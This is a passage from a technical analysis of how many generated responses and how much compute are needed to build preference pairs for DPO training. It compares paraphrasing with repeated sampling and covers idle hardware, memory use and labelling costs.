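5. The bracket is at least $2(1-p_j^S)+2\big(1-(1-p_j)^S\big)$, with equality for $S>2$ only when $p_j=\tfrac12$. If a share $f$ of the prompts has a pair at the end, this gives $T\ge(1+2f)N$.
6. Dividing by the $fN$ finished pairs gives at least $2+1/f$ responses per pair.

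The bound is 3 responses per pair if sampling continues until every prompt has a pair, and 4 if it stops when half the prompts have one. Paraphrasing takes two responses per pair, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is at least 1.5 times as efficient as sampling.

The paper then counts the responses needed to get pairs for about half of 987 MetaMathQA prompts. Llama-3 generated 3,897 responses to complete 495 pairs, an average of 7.87 per pair, and Mistral generated 3,855 to complete 506, an average of 7.62. The paper calls these averages "per prompt", but each model generated just under four responses per prompt. Dividing the per-pair averages by two gives the claimed fourfold speed-up.

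The claim is about the number of responses, and total running time would fall by less. *Part II* (2025), which describes a system for reinforcement learning, reports that generation typically takes over 70% of training time. At 70%, making generation four times as fast would make the whole run only 2.1 times as fast.

### The missing cost of wrong answers

Counting only the two paraphrases leaves out the generation of wrong answers. MetaMathQA contains no wrong answers, so the policy had to generate them before it could paraphrase both responses.

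Suppose the policy solves every prompt with probability $p$ and sampling continues until every prompt has what it needs. Getting one wrong answer takes an average of $1/(1-p)$ responses. Getting one answer of each kind takes

$$1+p\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac1p=\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}-1$$

The first response is either correct or wrong, and the other two terms give the expected number of further responses needed to get one of the opposite kind. Paraphrasing takes $1/(1-p)+2$ responses. Sampling therefore takes $1/p-3$ more responses than paraphrasing, so paraphrasing takes fewer only when $p$ is below one third. We calculated this correction and the figures below ourselves.

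| Chance of a correct answer | Sampling both answers | Sampling a wrong answer, then paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 |

The static dataset supplies correct answers, which the model rarely produces when $p = 0.1$. When $p = 0.9$, wrong answers are scarce, and both methods have to keep sampling until the model produces one. Training raises $p$, so paraphrasing becomes less attractive in later rounds.

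### Mixed difficulty and stopping early

Average accuracy isn't enough to choose between the methods when prompts differ in difficulty. If the policy solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%. Sampling then takes 10.1 responses per pair and paraphrasing takes 7.6, with the whole saving coming from the difficult prompts. If the policy had a 50% chance of solving every prompt, paraphrasing would take more responses than sampling.

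Stopping early also changes the comparison, because some sampled answers never end up in a pair. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly and sampling stops once half the prompts have pairs, sampling takes two rounds, or four responses per pair. Paraphrasing takes one round to get wrong answers for half the prompts. That is two responses per pair, plus two paraphrases, so the methods tie at four. When prompts differ in difficulty, stopping early lets sampling skip the hardest ones, where paraphrasing would have saved the most.

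We can use this to correct the measured speed-up roughly. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 74% for Llama-3 and 41% for Mistral. These match the models' GSM8K scores, so they are only a guide to accuracy on MetaMathQA.

Mistral's accuracy is 41%, so it answers 59% of the prompts incorrectly in the first round. Each wrong answer therefore takes 1.7 responses on average, and each pair takes 3.7 including the paraphrases.

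Llama-3 answers 26% of prompts incorrectly in the first round. After two rounds, 25% of prompts have one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer comes second in about half of those cases, so the second round raises the share of prompts with a wrong answer by about 12 percentage points, to 38%. By then Llama-3 has written 1.74 responses per prompt, or 4.6 for each prompt with a wrong answer. Later wrong answers take more responses to find because the remaining prompts tend to be easier, so the total is at least 6.6 responses per pair.

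| Responses per pair | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling both answers, measured | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Paraphrasing, as Zhang and colleagues count it | 2 | 2 |
| Paraphrasing, including wrong answers | At least 6.6 | 3.7 |
| The same, after dropping pairs with a changed answer | At least 8.3 | 6.3 |

The last row uses the earlier estimates that both answers survive paraphrasing in 79% of Llama-3's pairs and 59% of Mistral's. Before the other pairs are filtered out, the fourfold speed-up shrinks to about twofold for Mistral and at most 1.2-fold for Llama-3. Filtering them out reduces Mistral's speed-up to 1.2-fold and eliminates Llama-3's.

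Paraphrasing requires two generated responses per pair when the static dataset already holds both responses, as ordinary preference data do. In Zhang's chat experiments, two paraphrases replaced five samples and a labelling step. For maths, paraphrasing would also generate fewer responses if the dataset included wrong solutions, whatever the model's accuracy, because sampling until the model has given both a correct and a wrong answer takes at least three responses on average.

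These counts treat a paraphrase and a sample as using the same computing resources. Under the first table's assumptions, the model reads three times as much text for a paraphrase, because the input includes the original response and the instruction. Longer inputs also use more memory during generation. Reading takes relatively little compute, so the extra reading reduces the saving but doesn't reverse it when both responses are available.

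### Waiting for the slowest response

*DORA* (2026) explains that in synchronous online training, a step can't start until every response from the previous step is finished. One long response can therefore delay the whole step, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most of the hardware may sit idle until it ends. Suppose a batch has 63 responses of 300 tokens and one of 2,000. If each response has its own slot and all slots generate tokens at the same speed, the slots are busy 16% of the time on average.

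Paraphrasing and one-off sampling largely avoid this waiting because a free slot can start on the next prompt. Semi-online DPO avoids some of it because, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, the generator can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ steps in parallel. With 64 prompts per step and $s=10$, that is 640 prompts at once. In most of their tests, refreshing the generator every 10 steps worked about as well as refreshing it every step, so this can often cut waiting with little loss in performance.

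Developers can also generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran online DPO on responses that the policy had generated one step earlier. On four A100s, this trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model 25% faster than the synchronous version, with the same final quality. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster.

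Better software probably accounts for some of the 25%. The synchronous run generated text with a training library, while the asynchronous run used vLLM, a dedicated generation library. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM was 12 times as fast. Anyone still sampling with a training library should switch to a generation library before changing the method.

Separate GPUs still sit idle when generation and training take different amounts of time, and responses become less useful as they age. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO tolerated old responses better than PPO and RLOO, another reinforcement-learning method. In *OPPO*'s tests of PPO-based training, responses up to five steps old slowed learning and lowered final quality.

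### Memory, labelling and people's time

Online training keeps more models in memory at once than one-off sampling, where developers can load the generator, the reward model and the trainer one after another on the same hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes 16 GB, so keeping a separate generator and a reward model of that size loaded during training adds 32 GB before counting working memory. A verifier needs almost no GPU memory. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight for inference.

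A commercial judge adds a charge for every call. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues paid $60 for 500 preference labels from GPT-4, or 12 cents each. At that price, one label for each of 10,000 prompts would cost $1,200. Comparing every pair among five responses takes ten labels per prompt, which would cost $12,000. Prices have changed since 2024.

With human annotators, the schedule matters as much as the number of labels. At one minute per comparison, labelling 10,000 pairs takes 167 hours. With one-off sampling, annotators can label all the pairs in one block, whereas online DPO with 64 prompts per step would have to pause training 157 times to wait for labels. Pan and colleagues cite this need for frequent judgements as a reason to generate the new pairs before training.

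Engineers' time is harder to estimate, and unstable training takes up more of it. Developers can restart a failed run on stored pairs with the same data, but restarting an online run means paying for new responses and labels.
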